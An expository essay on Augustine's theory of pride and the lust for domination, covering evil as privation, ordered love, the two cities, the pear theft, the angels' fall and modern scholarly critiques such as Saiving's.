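# Augustine on pride and the lust for domination as the roots of power-seeking

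## Augustine's world and the ideas his account rests on

Augustine of Hippo (354–430) was a Christian philosopher and a bishop in Roman North Africa. For well over a thousand years, the Western church treated him as a leading authority on sin, grace and freedom. He often returned to the question of why people seek power over one another. His answer starts with pride (*superbia*), the craving for undue exaltation by which a creature abandons God and treats itself as its own source and end. He traced the history of pride and its effects back to an angel who lacked nothing. He thought that among creatures who live together, pride becomes the lust for domination (*libido dominandi*), a desire to subject others to one's will for its own sake, which can master whoever has it.

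These claims depend on a view of good and evil that few modern readers share. Augustine developed it while leaving Manichaeism for Christianity, and his reasons for leaving bear on nearly everything he says about how wrongdoing starts.

### Life and works

Augustine came from Thagaste, in what is now Algeria. His mother was a devout Christian, and his father accepted baptism only on his deathbed. The family had middling means and strained to pay for his education in rhetoric, hoping it would lead to a high post in the imperial administration. He came close to one in the 380s, when he held a publicly paid chair of rhetoric in Milan, then the capital of the western empire, and gave official speeches of praise at the imperial court. His later writing about ambition and the hunger for praise is partly about himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Augustine of Hippo*,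 he gave up the chair and his prospects in 386, when he converted to an ascetic form of Christianity. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, baptised him the following Easter. Back in Africa, he became a priest at the port of Hippo Regius in 391, apparently against his will, and its bishop about five years later.

Six of his works matter most here. *On Free Choice* (*De libero arbitrio*) is a dialogue that he began in 388 and finished perhaps as late as 395. It opens with his friend Evodius asking whether God is the cause of evil (in Peter King's translation, *The Free Choice of the Will*, 2010). In the *Confessions* (about 396–400), Augustine tells God the story of his life up to his conversion, then turns to memory, time and creation. *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* (about 401–416) comments on the opening chapters of the Bible. In *On the Trinity*, which he began in 399 and finished in 419 or later,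 he looks for an image of God in the human mind.

The longest of these works is the *City of God*. Alaric's Goths sacked Rome in 410, and pagan critics blamed the disaster on the empire's turn to Christianity. Augustine began his reply in 412 and spent fourteen years on it. The first ten of its twenty-two books answer the critics, and the rest follow two societies, or "cities", from the creation of the angels to the last judgment. The *Enchiridion*, a much shorter handbook of Christian belief that he wrote late in life, contains his plainest statement of what evil is.

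### What he rejected in Manichaeism

In *Confessions* IV.1, Augustine looks back on nine years, from his nineteenth year to his twenty-eighth, when he was deceived and deceived others. He had joined the Manichaeans, whose religion originated in Persia and explained the world as a mixture of two eternal powers, one good and one evil. They taught that the human soul was a piece of God that had fallen into matter and remained a stranger there, even in its own body.

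Augustine reports that the question of where evil comes from had troubled him since his youth, and Manichaeism offered an answer that cleared God of all blame. But it denied God's omnipotence, since a God with an eternal rival does not rule everything. It also let a Manichaean blame his bad impulses on an alien substance inside him. Augustine rejects this in Book VIII of the *Confessions*, where he describes really wanting both to live as an ascetic and to go on with his old sexual life, and insists that both wills were his.

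After Augustine left Manichaeism, he could no longer trace a bad will to an evil power, because he denied that one existed. Nor could he blame the creature's nature, since God had made it, or God himself, who is good. He also rejected the explanation given by Plotinus, the third-century Platonist whose books had helped him leave Manichaeism. Plotinus identified evil with formless matter, but Augustine replied that the capacity to take on form is itself a good and comes from God. He still had to explain how a good creature, made of nothing bad, could choose badly.

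In the 420s Julian of Aeclanum, a former bishop, accused Augustine of having slid back into Manichaean fatalism. Julian was attacking Augustine's doctrine of original sin, which holds that all of Adam's descendants inherit his guilt and cannot stop sinning without God's help. The charge has some force against that doctrine but much less against Augustine's account of how sin began, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he always allowed that the first human beings could have chosen otherwise.

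### Evil as a lack

Augustine believed that everything that exists comes from a good God, so he had to explain what evil is. Following the Platonists, he argued that evil is a privation, meaning a lack or corruption of good, with no nature of its own. His example in the *Enchiridion* (in the version hosted by IntraText) is a wound. When a doctor cures a wound, it doesn't leave the body and go somewhere else. It stops existing, because it was only damage to the flesh, which is itself a good thing.

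An absence is a defect only when the missing thing belongs to a creature's or object's nature. Blindness is a defect in an eye because seeing is part of what an eye is, but a stone that cannot see lacks nothing it should have. In *City of God* XII.1, Augustine reasons from the defect back to the nature, arguing that to call something a fault is to admit that the nature it spoils was good. It follows that nothing can be wholly evil, so for Augustine even the devil has a good nature. In *Enchiridion* 12, he writes that the good in a creature can shrink or grow, but some must remain for as long as the creature exists. He adds in the next chapter that where there is no good there can be no evil. A hole in a coat is similar, since it disappears if the whole coat wears away.

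None of this makes evil harmless or unreal. A car without brakes kills people by what it lacks.

Pain is harder to explain as an absence of good, since a toothache feels like something present. Augustine remarks in *City of God* XII.1 that a nature able to suffer is better than a stone that cannot, but this concerns the worth of the sufferer and doesn't explain the pain. The theory explains wrongdoing better. A man who beats someone needs strong hands and good eyesight, and in *On Free Choice* Augustine argues that hands and eyes remain goods even when people use them for cruel or shameful things. He says the same of free will, without which nobody could live rightly. The fault therefore lies in what the attacker wants, since everything he uses is good.

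### What the will loves, and in what order

Augustine explains desire by comparing it to weight. In the physics of his day, weight carried a body to its proper place, whether up or down. Stones fall, fire rises, and oil poured under water floats to the top. "My weight is my love," Augustine writes in *Confessions* XIII.9, and it carries him wherever he goes. Love in this sense is broader than affection and means the direction of a person's will. He often uses "love" and "will" interchangeably.

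A person can know what is good without acting on it. A smoker, for example, may know the medical evidence thoroughly and still smoke. Augustine writes in *City of God* XI.28 that a good man is one who loves what is good, not one who merely knows it. He adds that good and bad loves can exist in the same person, one growing as the other weakens.

Despite the comparison with falling stones, Augustine thinks people can help what they do, because they can consent to an impulse or refuse it. He adapted this idea from the Stoics. Suppose someone passes an open drawer with cash in it. She can't control seeing the money or feeling tempted to take it, but she can decide whether to consent to the temptation. She has a will to steal only if she consents, and she is then responsible for it even if someone walks in and she never touches the money.

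Near the end of Book II of *On Free Choice*, Augustine says that the things sinners pursue are "by no means evil"; the evil lies in the will's turning away from a greater good to get them. In the text of *Confessions* II.5 hosted by Hanover College, he counts worldly honour and the power to command and overcome others among these real but lesser goods. He therefore cannot say that power corrupts because it is bad in itself, so his complaint has to be about the place it takes among the things a person loves.

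Augustine's shortest definition of virtue is ordered love, which means loving each thing according to its worth, with God loved above all. A father who skips his daughter's operation to impress his manager loves both his daughter and his job, and both deserve love, but he puts the job first when his daughter should come first. Augustine applies the same idea to self-love. The biblical command to love one's neighbour as oneself assumes a properly ordered self-love, and he objects only to the kind that puts the self in God's place.

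He also distinguishes enjoying a thing, or holding to it for its own sake, from using it, or wanting it for the sake of something else. A miser enjoys money that he ought to use. Strictly, only God is fit to be enjoyed, and Augustine saw that this raised the question of whether we should use other people. In *On Christian Teaching*, his early handbook on reading the Bible, he tentatively said yes, meaning that we should want our neighbour's true happiness just as we want our own. Later he preferred to speak of people enjoying one another "in God". The change was sensible, given how much he would write against treating people as means to one's own greatness.

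### Goods that sharing does not shrink

Augustine builds a good deal on the difference between common and private goods. A common good is one that all can share without loss. If thirty children learn the multiplication table, for example, each of them has all of it. A private good is one that somebody holds as their own to the exclusion of others, such as a loaf of bread, which nobody else can eat once one person has eaten it.

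Augustine's main example of a common good in *On Free Choice* is truth, so a reader who does not believe in God can still follow the distinction. For Augustine, truth and God are ultimately the same, and God is the common good of every mind. In *City of God* XV.5 he goes further, saying that goodness increases when people share it in friendship and that anyone unwilling to share it cannot have it at all. For example, a person who wants to be the only generous one in town is not generous.

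For Augustine, the will goes wrong when it turns from the common good to a private one. Private goods are not bad in themselves. People have to eat, and even the virtues belong to individuals, since nobody becomes brave through someone else's bravery. *On Free Choice* describes three ways the will can turn from the common good: wanting to be one's own master, prying into what is not one's concern, and living for bodily pleasure. In translation, the person who does so becomes "proud, curious, and self-indulgent". The first of these, wanting to be one's own master, leads to Augustine's account of the angels.

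### Angels, humans and the two cities

For Augustine, an angel is a created mind. Genesis does not say when God made the angels, and in *City of God* XI.9 Augustine suggests that the opening verses include them under the name "heaven" or "light". Like everything else God made, angels are good. They can also change, because God made them out of nothing and not out of himself.

They cannot make themselves happy, either. Augustine argues in *City of God* XII.1 that a being that was happy through itself could never become miserable, since it cannot lose itself. But some angels did become miserable, so their happiness must have come from something they could lose, which for Augustine can only be God. The good angels held on to God, the good common to them all. The others fell in love with their own power, as if they could be their own good, and dropped to a private good. Both groups had the same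 maker and nature, and differed only in what they willed.

Human beings divide along the same line as the angels, so Augustine counts two cities and not four, with good angels and good people in one and bad angels and bad people in the other. A city here is a body of citizens held together by a shared love, without walls or territory. Angels and humans are very unlike each other, so what sorts them must be something they share, and both have wills.

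*City of God* XIV.28 gives the best-known statement of the idea. Augustine writes that love of self, carried as far as contempt for God, made the earthly city, and that love of God, carried as far as contempt for self, made the heavenly one. He adds that rulers and subjects in the heavenly city serve one another, while in the earthly city a single passion controls both the princes and the nations they conquer. The Victorian translator Marcus Dods called this passion "the love of ruling". The version in Plough's *The Pilgrim City* has "the lust for domination", which is closer to the Latin.

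He had drawn much the same contrast a few years earlier in *The Literal Meaning of Genesis*. In the translation that Washington State University provides, a social love rules a neighbour for the neighbour's good, while a selfish love rules for its own advantage. There too the two loves divide the angels as well as the human race. The article *The Relationship between Augustine's Anthropological Duality and His Doctrine of the Two Cities* suggests that including the angels was a late development, and that before about 415 Augustine's cities contained only humans. But it also quotes a line from *On Instructing Beginners* (about 400–405) in which all people and all spirits who humbly seek God's glory already belong to one society.

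Augustine holds that members of the heavenly and earthly cities attend the same churches and serve in the same governments, and that they will stay mixed until the last judgment. The heavenly city therefore can't be equated with the church, or the earthly city with Rome or the state in general. Only God knows who belongs to which city, because the members differ in the direction of their love, which nobody else can see and which people often misjudge even in themselves.

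## Pride: treating oneself as one's own source

In *The City of God* XIV.13, Augustine defines pride as "the craving for undue exaltation". He is explaining why Adam and Eve, whom God had made good, ate the one fruit God had forbidden them. He says that their wills had gone bad before they touched the fruit, and that this began with pride.

### The definition, clause by clause

Since pride is a craving, the fault lies in what someone wants and not simply in what he believes about himself. A man who thinks he sings better than he does is mistaken about his voice, and he may cheerfully change his mind once he hears a recording. Rising is not itself a fault, since Augustine says in the same chapter that it is good for the heart to rise, provided it rises towards God and not towards itself.

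Exaltation becomes undue when the soul abandons God, to whom it ought to cleave, and becomes "a kind of end to itself" in Marcus Dods's translation. Augustine's Latin word is *principium*, which means a beginning or source. Making oneself one's own end is ordinary selfishness, doing everything for one's own sake, whereas someone who treats himself as his own source behaves as if everything he has and is came from himself. An heir who talks about his fortune as though he had earned it does this on a small scale.

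For Augustine, every creature owes God its existence, its intelligence and even its power to love, so no creature can really be its own source. He says "a kind of" because a creature can only behave as if it were its own source.

Augustine goes on to say that all this happens when the soul pleases itself too much. He means too much in comparison with the unchangeable good, which ought to please it more. A creature may still take some pleasure in itself, as his idea of ordered self-love would lead one to expect. High rank does not excuse going further. Augustine writes in XIV.4 that not even an angel may live by an angel's own standard, and that a human being who lives by a merely human one resembles the devil.

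### Why the evil will came before the act

Augustine gives three reasons for thinking that Adam and Eve were already corrupt when they ate the forbidden fruit. One draws on Jesus's saying that a bad tree bears bad fruit. Augustine treats the act of eating as the bad fruit, so Adam and Eve must already have been bad. Since God had made their nature good, only their own wills could have corrupted it.

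Augustine also argues that Adam listened with pleasure to the serpent's promise, "Ye shall be as gods", because he had already begun to live for himself. Such a promise attracts only someone who already wants what it offers.

His other reason is that the command was easy to keep. God had given Adam and Eve safety and abundance and asked one thing of them, which Augustine describes in XIV.15 as "a single very brief and very light precept". They had no need to eat the forbidden fruit, so Augustine concludes that they despised the authority behind the command.

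The argument that a bad act needs a bad will before it raises the question of what comes before the bad will. Augustine addresses that question when he discusses the angels. Here he says only that the falling away was spontaneous and that it was possible because God had made human beings out of nothing.

Since the hidden ruin comes before the open one, and nobody recognises it as ruin, Augustine concludes that an open and undeniable sin can do a proud person good. The apostle Peter boasted that he would never desert Jesus, then denied three times that he knew him, and wept. Augustine thinks Peter was healthier when he wept than when he boasted. Adam and Eve missed their chance to benefit from an open sin. When God questioned them, Eve blamed the serpent, while Adam blamed Eve and pointed out that God had given her to him. Neither asked for pardon, and Augustine calls the search for an excuse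 a worse pride than the one that led to the sin.

### Why humility raises and pride lowers

Augustine admits that it sounds contradictory to say that loftiness debases and lowliness exalts. He argues that a creature gets whatever height it has by holding on to what is above it. Nothing is higher than God, so a creature that submits to God rises as far as a creature can. One that refuses loses its hold on God and falls.

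Augustine insists that lifting oneself up is already a fall, not just something punished by a later one. He points out that a psalm speaks of God casting people down when they lifted themselves up, not afterwards. A person who turns towards himself doesn't stop existing, but Augustine says that his being contracts and comes nearer to nothing. He compares such a person to someone who turns away from a light as if he were a light himself, when following it would have made him light. Adam and Eve could even have had what the serpent offered, because in Augustine's view creatures become "gods" by sharing in the true God.

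Some of this makes sense without belief in God. A scientist who cares more about being original than about being right will stop checking her results against other people's, and her work will get worse as her opinion of it rises. But it gets worse by a standard she didn't set, the truth about her subject. Someone who thinks no such standard applies to a whole life has no reason to agree that a contented tyrant has become less than he was.

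### Pride as the widest kind of greed

The line about pride as the beginning of sin comes from Sirach 10, part of a book of Jewish wisdom that Augustine accepted as scripture. But he also accepted 1 Timothy, where Paul writes that the love of money is the root of all evils (6:10). The two verses conflict if pride and greed are separate vices, since they can't both come first.

Augustine reconciled the two verses by broadening the meaning of greed. In *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* XI.15, as Mann (2006) reports in *Pride and Preference*, he proposes that Paul had more than money in mind. Greed in the broad sense is the desire for more than one merits, and it comes from a perverse love of self. Augustine says that this kind of greed is pride, and that it brought down the devil, whose greed was presumably not for money. He had already broadened the word in *On Free Choice*, where avarice concerns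 not only silver but everything that people desire without measure, wherever someone wants more than enough. A medieval anthology quoted this sentence, and the Electronic Manipulus florum's *Auaricia f* prints the quotation beside the original.

*On the Trinity* XII.9 connects wanting more with wanting something private. For Augustine, God's creation is a whole that all creatures share, and a soul could have lived well in it under God's laws. Instead the soul falls in love with its own power and wants something beyond the whole, to govern by its own law. Since nothing is bigger than the whole, the soul can get only a part and ends up with less, much as a resident who can walk anywhere in a shared park might fence off a corner and spend his time guarding it. Augustine's Latin for the soul's part is *privatam partem*, and the adjective comes from a verb meaning "to deprive".

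If greed covers every excessive desire, as this solution requires, it explains less about any particular one. Mann also notices a circle in the verses from Sirach. Pride is the beginning of all sin, but in the neighbouring verse the beginning of pride is departure from God, which is surely a sin. If "beginning" means the earliest event in both verses, each sin has to come before the other. Mann considers reading the word as identity, so that pride is departure from God, but he objects that reading both verses this way would make all sin identical to pride. The objection is weaker than it looks, since a word can have different meanings in neighbouring verses. In *City of God* XIV.13, leaving God is already part of what pride is. A reader can therefore take "beginning" to mean what pride consists in when the verse is about departure, and where sin started when the verse is about sin.

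### The theft of the pears

In Book II of the *Confessions*, Augustine tries to find pride in a small and puzzling act. Late one night in his sixteenth year, he and some friends went to a pear tree near his family's vineyard, shook it, and carried off great loads of fruit. They ate a little and threw the rest to the pigs.

In *The Confessions of St. Augustin in Thirteen Books*, Augustine rules out the usual motives for his theft of some pears. He was neither hungry nor poor, the pears had no special colour or flavour, and he already had plenty of better ones. He can't plead ignorance, because he believes that God has written the law against theft in every human heart. A murderer is easier to understand, because he wants his victim's wife or property, fears a loss, or wants revenge. Augustine writes that even Catiline, a Roman conspirator notorious for killing people to keep in practice, did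 not love his crimes, but something else for whose sake he committed them. By that measure, Augustine's theft is harder to explain than Catiline's murders.

Augustine's first answer is that he was imitating God. He says that everyone who rises up against God imitates him perversely, by trying to have in their own right what belongs to God. He illustrates this with a list of vices. The ambitious, for instance, seek honour, and the powerful use cruelty to inspire fear, though God alone deserves the highest honour and the deepest fear. The theft was an attempt at omnipotence, since only God answers to nobody, and a boy who breaks a rule and gets away with it briefly enjoys something that looks like that freedom. Augustine calls it the "imperfect liberty" of a captive, who could not overturn God's law and so evaded it in secret.

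Augustine's other explanation for the theft is the company he was in, since he is sure he would not have stolen the pears alone. Among his friends, he was ashamed of not being shameless, and he wanted their praise. Schmid (2017), in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, discusses Robert O'Connell's 1969 objection that the two explanations conflict, because a boy who wants to prove that he answers to nobody shouldn't care so much what his friends think. The philosopher Scott MacDonald replies that Augustine needed both motives to act. Schmid finds this too easy, because the more someone acts for approval, the less he is asserting his independence.

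Schmid is right about the tension, but it may lie in the boy's motives rather than in Augustine's analysis. A teenager who smokes behind the school to show that nobody can tell him what to do usually wants somebody to watch. Douglas, in *Saint Augustine, pears, and “mimetic cascades”*, reads the episode through René Girard, a theorist of imitation who said most of his ideas were already in Augustine. Douglas treats egoism and copying others as going together. We should expect this from Augustine's account of pride, since he thinks a creature that tries to rely on itself ends up relying on something lower than God.

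#### Did he love evil as evil?

After first telling the story, Augustine spends the rest of the book trying to work out what attracted him to the theft. Schmid observes that almost a third of the sentences in these passages end with a question mark. Many people remember the story as a confession that Augustine loved evil for its own sake, and his first telling gives that reading some support. He writes there that he wanted "the theft and sin itself", and that the boys enjoyed it all the more because it was against the rules.

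Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued that Augustine wanted to fit in with his friends, have a new experience, or enjoy breaking a rule, and accepted the wrongness as the way to get it. The wrongness itself, Aquinas held, cannot have been his main object. This fits Augustine's view of evil as a lack, since anyone who seems to love a lack must be attracted to some good that he has misplaced, which in this case was freedom.

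Mann disagrees, and he held to his view ten years later in *The Theft of the Pears* (2016). He asks us to imagine a rich man who buys a Monet and burns it. The man admires the painting, expects no profit, wants no publicity and isn't trying to impress anyone. His only reason is that he wants to do something aesthetically dreadful. Mann thinks the theft was like this, and that Augustine failed to make sense of it and meant his readers to fail too. Yet Mann also allows that the thief may pretend to himself that there is some goodness in the choice, "the thrill of doing something forbidden". A thrill is a low sort of good, so this concession brings Mann close to Aquinas, and the wrongness of the theft attracts the boy because of what it seems to give him.

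### What pride is not

English speakers use "pride" for several things that Augustine would have kept apart, including self-respect. In December 1955 Rosa Parks, a Black woman in Montgomery, Alabama, refused to give up her seat on a bus to a white passenger. Reformed Journal's *Was Rosa Parks Proud* (2006) argues that calling her proud justifies white privilege, since she acted on the conviction that she was a person worthy of dignity. She wasn't proud by Augustine's definition either. The people who wanted her to give up the seat were claiming a place above others, while she claimed a standing that she shared with every other passenger, and that claim didn't make her the source of her own worth.

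Ambition is a desire for honours, office or achievement. Augustine counts these as real though lesser goods, so wanting them need not be wrong. A surgeon may want to run her department because she would run it well. She becomes proud if she starts to treat her skill as something she owes to nobody and her judgment as answerable to nobody. That can happen whether or not she is promoted, and a man with no ambitions may also be proud if he thinks himself superior for lacking them.

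Augustine lists pride separately from boastfulness in a passage from *City of God* XII that the Electronic Manipulus florum's *Auaricia i* reproduces. He attributes boastfulness to a soul that perversely loves to receive human praise, rather than to the praise itself, and pride to a soul that perversely loves its own power. Someone who loves praise depends on an audience, but a proud person may not. A violinist who thinks nobody in the hall is fit to judge him may be indifferent to applause and much prouder than one who sulks when the applause is thin. The two faults often occur together, as they did among the boys at the pear tree.

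Envy is pain at someone else's good, so it needs a rival. A runner who finishes tenth and is pleased to hear that the winner has broken an ankle is envious but gains nothing from the injury. Pride can exist without a rival, though it easily leads to envy, because a person who wants to stand above everyone resents anyone who stands as high. Augustine puts them in that order in *Of Nature and Grace*, where the devil falls through pride and only afterwards envies the human beings who have not yet fallen.

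### Is pride in every sin?

In the same chapter of *Of Nature and Grace*, XXIX.33, Augustine concedes that not every sin is pride. He wrote the work around 415 against Pelagius, a monk from Britain who taught that people could avoid sin by their own efforts. Pelagius had argued that every sin is contempt of God and that all contempt of God is pride, so every sin is pride. Augustine replies that many sins come from pride, but "not all things which are wrongly done are done proudly". His examples are the ignorant, the weak, and people who do wrong while weeping and sorrowful.

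Even so, in that chapter he defends the verse from Sirach that calls pride the beginning of all sin. He argues that pride overthrew the devil, with whom sin started, and then overthrew Adam and Eve in the same way. Pride can therefore be the origin of all sin without being present in every sinful act. Mann illustrates the difference with a man who says that turning down a job was the beginning of all his troubles. The man means that this refusal led to the rest, not that he refused another job each time something went wrong.

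The Latin of *City of God* XIV.13 supports this reading. In Dods's translation, Augustine asks about the origin of "our evil will", which sounds like a question about every sinner. A closer translation would be "what could the beginning of the evil will have been but pride?" In a chapter about Adam, this is most naturally read as a question about the past.

MacDonald thinks pride runs deeper than this. On his interpretation, anyone who prefers a lesser good to a greater one is deciding for himself how goods should rank, and so is claiming a power that belongs to God. That describes some people well, but it is hard to apply to a mother who has not slept, snaps at her child and immediately regrets it. She still accepts the order of goods and knows she fell short of it. Mann makes a similar point about Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who steals a loaf of bread out of desperation.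 Mann adds that even a deliberate wrongdoer may want only to flout a law, not to replace it.

Augustine may have changed his mind about pride. Couenhoven (2008), in *‘Not every wrong is done with pride’*, argues that Augustine treated pride as the basic sin in his earlier work but gave this view up during his dispute with the Pelagians, when he came to think that sin after the fall takes no single form. Couenhoven notes that the sermons scholars most often cite for the older view date from before 415. In *A Treatise on the grace of christ, and on original sin*, written against the Pelagians in about 418, Augustine also names cupidity, or disordered desire, as the root of evil things. This is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because he had by then broadened his idea of greed to include pride.

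Augustine could still trace weakness and ignorance to pride, since he believed that people suffer from both because of Adam's sin. But that answer depends on an inherited fall, and for readers who don't believe in one, his concession leaves pride as one cause of wrongdoing among several. Pride may still best explain some wrongs, including much of what people do to get power, but the evidence for that has to come from those cases.

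### Saiving's objection

Valerie Saiving made the best-known modern criticism of the idea that pride is the typical sin. In *The Human Situation*, Saiving (1960) complained that male theologians had described the temptations of men and taken them for everyone's. Her main target was the theology of her own century, including Reinhold Niebuhr's, but her objection also applies to Augustine. *Time* magazine reported on the essay that June, as Religion Dispatches' *A Feminine Complaint Against Theologians* recounts, and it later became a founding text of feminist theology.

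Saiving argued that women in a society like hers tend to fail in ways that "pride" and "will-to-power" cannot describe. In a passage quoted in Scriptorium Daily's *(How) Do Women Sin?*, she suggests "triviality, distractability, and diffuseness" as better terms, along with the lack of an organising centre and dependence on others for one's sense of who one is. Such a person has too little self, unlike the proud man, who has too much. A woman who has given up her friends, her work and her opinions to keep her household content hasn't exalted herself. If her minister tells her that sin is self-assertion and love is self-sacrifice, he gives her religious reasons to keep giving these things up.

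Some critics have questioned Saiving's psychology. She tied these faults to what she called the basic feminine character structure, though she did say that they were not confined to women. Couenhoven notes that Saiving's account of development resembles one that other feminists later disputed. Her objection still holds if it is based on power instead of sex, since people of either sex who depend on the goodwill of others have strong reasons to be self-effacing.

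Couenhoven defends Augustine by arguing that in his later work he largely agrees with his feminist critics. The later Augustine thought that sin often appears as ignorance and weakness, without self-aggrandisement. He did not generally condemn self-love either, and by humility he meant finding one's rightful place, which for someone who has sunk below it would mean rising to it. This is a fair defence, though it partly concedes Saiving's point and does little for people who heard only the warnings against pride.

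Another reply is that losing oneself in another person is also disordered love. The woman in the example has given her husband a place that Augustine reserves for God, and he could call that a fault without calling it pride. He clearly saw a similar fault in the gang of adolescent boys at the pear tree. The boy who was ashamed of not being shameless was depending on others to tell him who he was, which is close to the last item on Saiving's list. But when Augustine later defined the origin of the evil will, he wrote about self-exaltation and left out this dependence on others.

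## The first angel's fall: a wrong choice with no need behind it

Augustine thought that sin began before the human race existed, with the angel who became the devil of Christian tradition. Adam and Eve could each blame someone else for their sin, and did, but this angel had no one else to blame. Augustine returned to the angel's fall over several decades, mainly in *On Free Choice*, *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* and Books XI and XII of the *City of God*.

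Scripture contains no story of the angels' fall, as Wiebe (2015) points out in *Demons in the Theology of Augustine*. Augustine built his account from scattered verses and from his conviction that everything God makes is good.

### What the angels did

In *On the City of God, Book XI*, Augustine writes that none of the angels began in darkness. God made them to live wisely and happily, which they could do only while they shared in his light, but some turned away from it. Augustine identifies the angels with the light of the first day in Genesis, so he reads God's dividing of the light from the darkness as the separation of the angels who remained in the light from those who turned away.

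The fallen angels turned to their own power instead of to God. In the opening chapter of Book XII of *City of God*, which an anthology prints as *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*, Augustine says they traded eternity for inflated pride, certain truth for cunning, and love for partisanship.

In XI.13, Augustine says the devil refuses to submit to his Creator and exults "as if in a private lordship of his own". In XIV.11, he adds that the devil preferred to rule, with something like the pomp of an emperor, rather than be anyone's subject. Augustine mentions no battle here and no plot to overthrow God. The devil had no realm to rule, because nothing lies outside God's power. Others may believe his claim to lordship and even serve him, but the claim is still false. Augustine calls the devil deceived as well as deceiving.

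Augustine writes in XII.3 that God's enemies have the will to oppose him but no power to hurt him, so they hurt only themselves. The fallen angels keep the life of reason, though folly darkens it, and could not lose it even if they wanted to.

### The verses behind the story

Augustine takes the human kings in two prophetic passages as figures of the devil. Isaiah mocks the king of Babylon as Lucifer, the fallen "son of the morning" (Isaiah 14). Ezekiel tells the king of Tyre that he was once in Eden, covered in precious stones and perfect in his ways (Ezekiel 28). The phrase about perfection is especially useful to Augustine because it implies that the devil was not bad from the start.

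John 8:44 was harder for Augustine to explain. Jesus says there that the devil was a murderer from the beginning and "abode not in the truth". The Manichaeans accepted the gospels and believed that the devil had an evil nature of his own. Augustine replies that saying the devil did not stay in the truth implies that he fell away from it, so Jesus was not calling him a stranger to the truth by nature.

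The verse continues "because the truth is not in him", which Augustine reads as evidence of the devil's fall rather than its cause. If a lack of truth had made the devil fall, God might have withheld something from him. Augustine argues that "because" can introduce evidence as well as a cause, as it does when we say "it must have rained, because the street is wet". His own example is a psalm in which the speaker says that he has called on God, "for You have heard me". Being heard proves that the speaker called, and in the same way the absence of truth in the devil proves that he left it.

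The first letter of John says that the devil sins "from the beginning". Augustine takes this to mean the beginning of sin, not of the devil's existence, because a sin that belonged to someone's nature would not be a sin. He also has to explain a line in his version of Job, echoed in a psalm, about a creature that God made for the angels to mock. He thinks this describes the devil's punishment. God foresaw the fall when he made the angel, and planned to use the devil's temptations to benefit the people they were meant to harm.

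Few modern scholars think that Isaiah or Ezekiel had the devil in mind. Augustine was not always sure about Ezekiel either. Wiebe reports that in *The Literal Meaning of Genesis*, Augustine thought the passage fitted the devil's followers better, meaning people who had shone in the church and then left it. But his account doesn't depend on these verses, because it rests mainly on the argument that a good God makes only good creatures.

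### Why pride came before envy

Christian writers before Augustine disagreed about the devil's motive. Wiebe lists Origen, Jerome and John Chrysostom among those who blamed pride, and Irenaeus, Tertullian and Cyprian among those who blamed envy. On the second view, the devil could not bear to see God make human beings in his own image. Augustine knew this view well, and his work on baptism quotes Cyprian, a third-century bishop of Carthage, who called jealousy the evil "by which an angel fell".

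Augustine argues in *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* XI.14, which Wiebe draws on, that envy presupposes pride, because only a person who already wants to be on top will resent someone above him. Envy therefore cannot have produced pride. *Augustine For Today* reproduces a passage of his preaching in which he calls envy the daughter of pride, a mother he says is never barren.

The devil came to envy human beings later, when he had fallen and they had not. The *Expositions on the Book of Psalms* describe this envy in almost the same words, and in XIV.11 it leads him to approach Eve through the serpent. Augustine can therefore accept the biblical saying that death entered the world through the devil's envy, since it explains how ruin reached human beings and not how the devil ruined himself.

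This order matters because if the sight of human beings had provoked the devil, his sin would have started with a rival, and he could have complained that God had promoted someone above him. An angel could fall through pride without any such provocation, even in a universe that contained only God and the angels.

### The argument by elimination

When people do wrong, we usually look for something that pushed them, such as hunger, fear, a violent father or bad friends. Augustine looked for something like this behind his own theft of the pears, and he found at least the friends. With the first angel there is nothing of the kind to find. He does not set out the case as a list, but its steps are these:

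1. God made every angel good, so none of them began with a flaw.
2. The angels who fell had the same nature as those who stood, so their nature did not make the difference.
3. An angel has no flesh to feed and cannot die, so neither hunger nor the fear of death drove it.
4. The first angel to fall had no childhood, no bad habits and no earlier sin.
5. No evil will existed before his, so nobody could have tempted him.
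6. Everything else that existed was good, and a good thing does not make a will bad.
7. He fell all the same.
8. Therefore only his will's own turn, away from God and towards himself, is left to account for the fall.

The first step lets Augustine say that God made an angel and that pride, not God, "made the devil", as he puts it in another passage in *Augustine For Today*.

In XII.6, Augustine defends the fifth and sixth steps by asking what could have made the first evil will bad. If it was something with a will of its own, that will cannot have been good, because a good will would not make another will bad. A bad will might, but it would have had to come earlier, so the evil will it produced would not be the first. Nor can an evil will have existed forever, because it would have to exist in some nature and harm it, and it can harm only a nature that has some good to lose.

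The cause might instead have been something without a will. Augustine thinks that anything equal to an angel or higher would have a good will, so this cause would have to be a lower thing, and lower things are good in their own way. As in *On Free Choice*, the wrong lies in the will's turning toward them. In XII.8, for example, he says that greed is not a fault in gold.

The sixth step is the easiest to doubt, since good things often seem to do harm. Rain, for example, is good but causes floods. Augustine would say that a flood damages fields but corrupts nobody's will, and that a person attracted by gold or beauty must still consent to the attraction. His argument therefore depends on the idea of consent that he took from the Stoics. Someone who thinks a strong enough attraction determines what a person will do has no reason to accept the sixth step.

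The list also covers only the first angel. The other angels who fell might have had the devil's example or encouragement, so for them Augustine has to rely on the point that encouragement works only on someone who agrees to it.

Augustine did not always think that humans and angels sinned in the same way. Wiebe, following the historian J. Patout Burns, says that in *On Free Choice* Augustine treated the devil's sin as worse, and as beyond remedy, because nobody had prompted it. Adam and Eve deserved some leniency because the devil had tempted them. By the time of *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* and the *City of God*, this difference had almost disappeared. Augustine now thought that Adam and Eve's pride was as spontaneous as the devil's, and that eating the fruit only revealed it.

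Wiebe's discussion of the body suggests why Augustine needs the angel's sin as an example when the human one is so similar. Human beings show what they love through what they do with food, money and other people. This takes a lifetime, and along the way they misread one another and themselves. On Wiebe's reading, an angel has no animal body to conceal what it loves, so its love is plain from the start. The story of Eden includes a serpent, a tree and a marriage, and a reader can easily mistake one of them for the cause of the sin.

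### What the angel's gifts had to do with it

Augustine ranks the angels above everything else that God made. They are intelligent, like human beings, and also immortal. These gifts did not cause the fall, because the angels who stayed faithful had them too. In XII.8 he says that pride is the fault of the soul that loves its own power too much and looks down on a higher and more just authority, not of power itself or whoever grants it.

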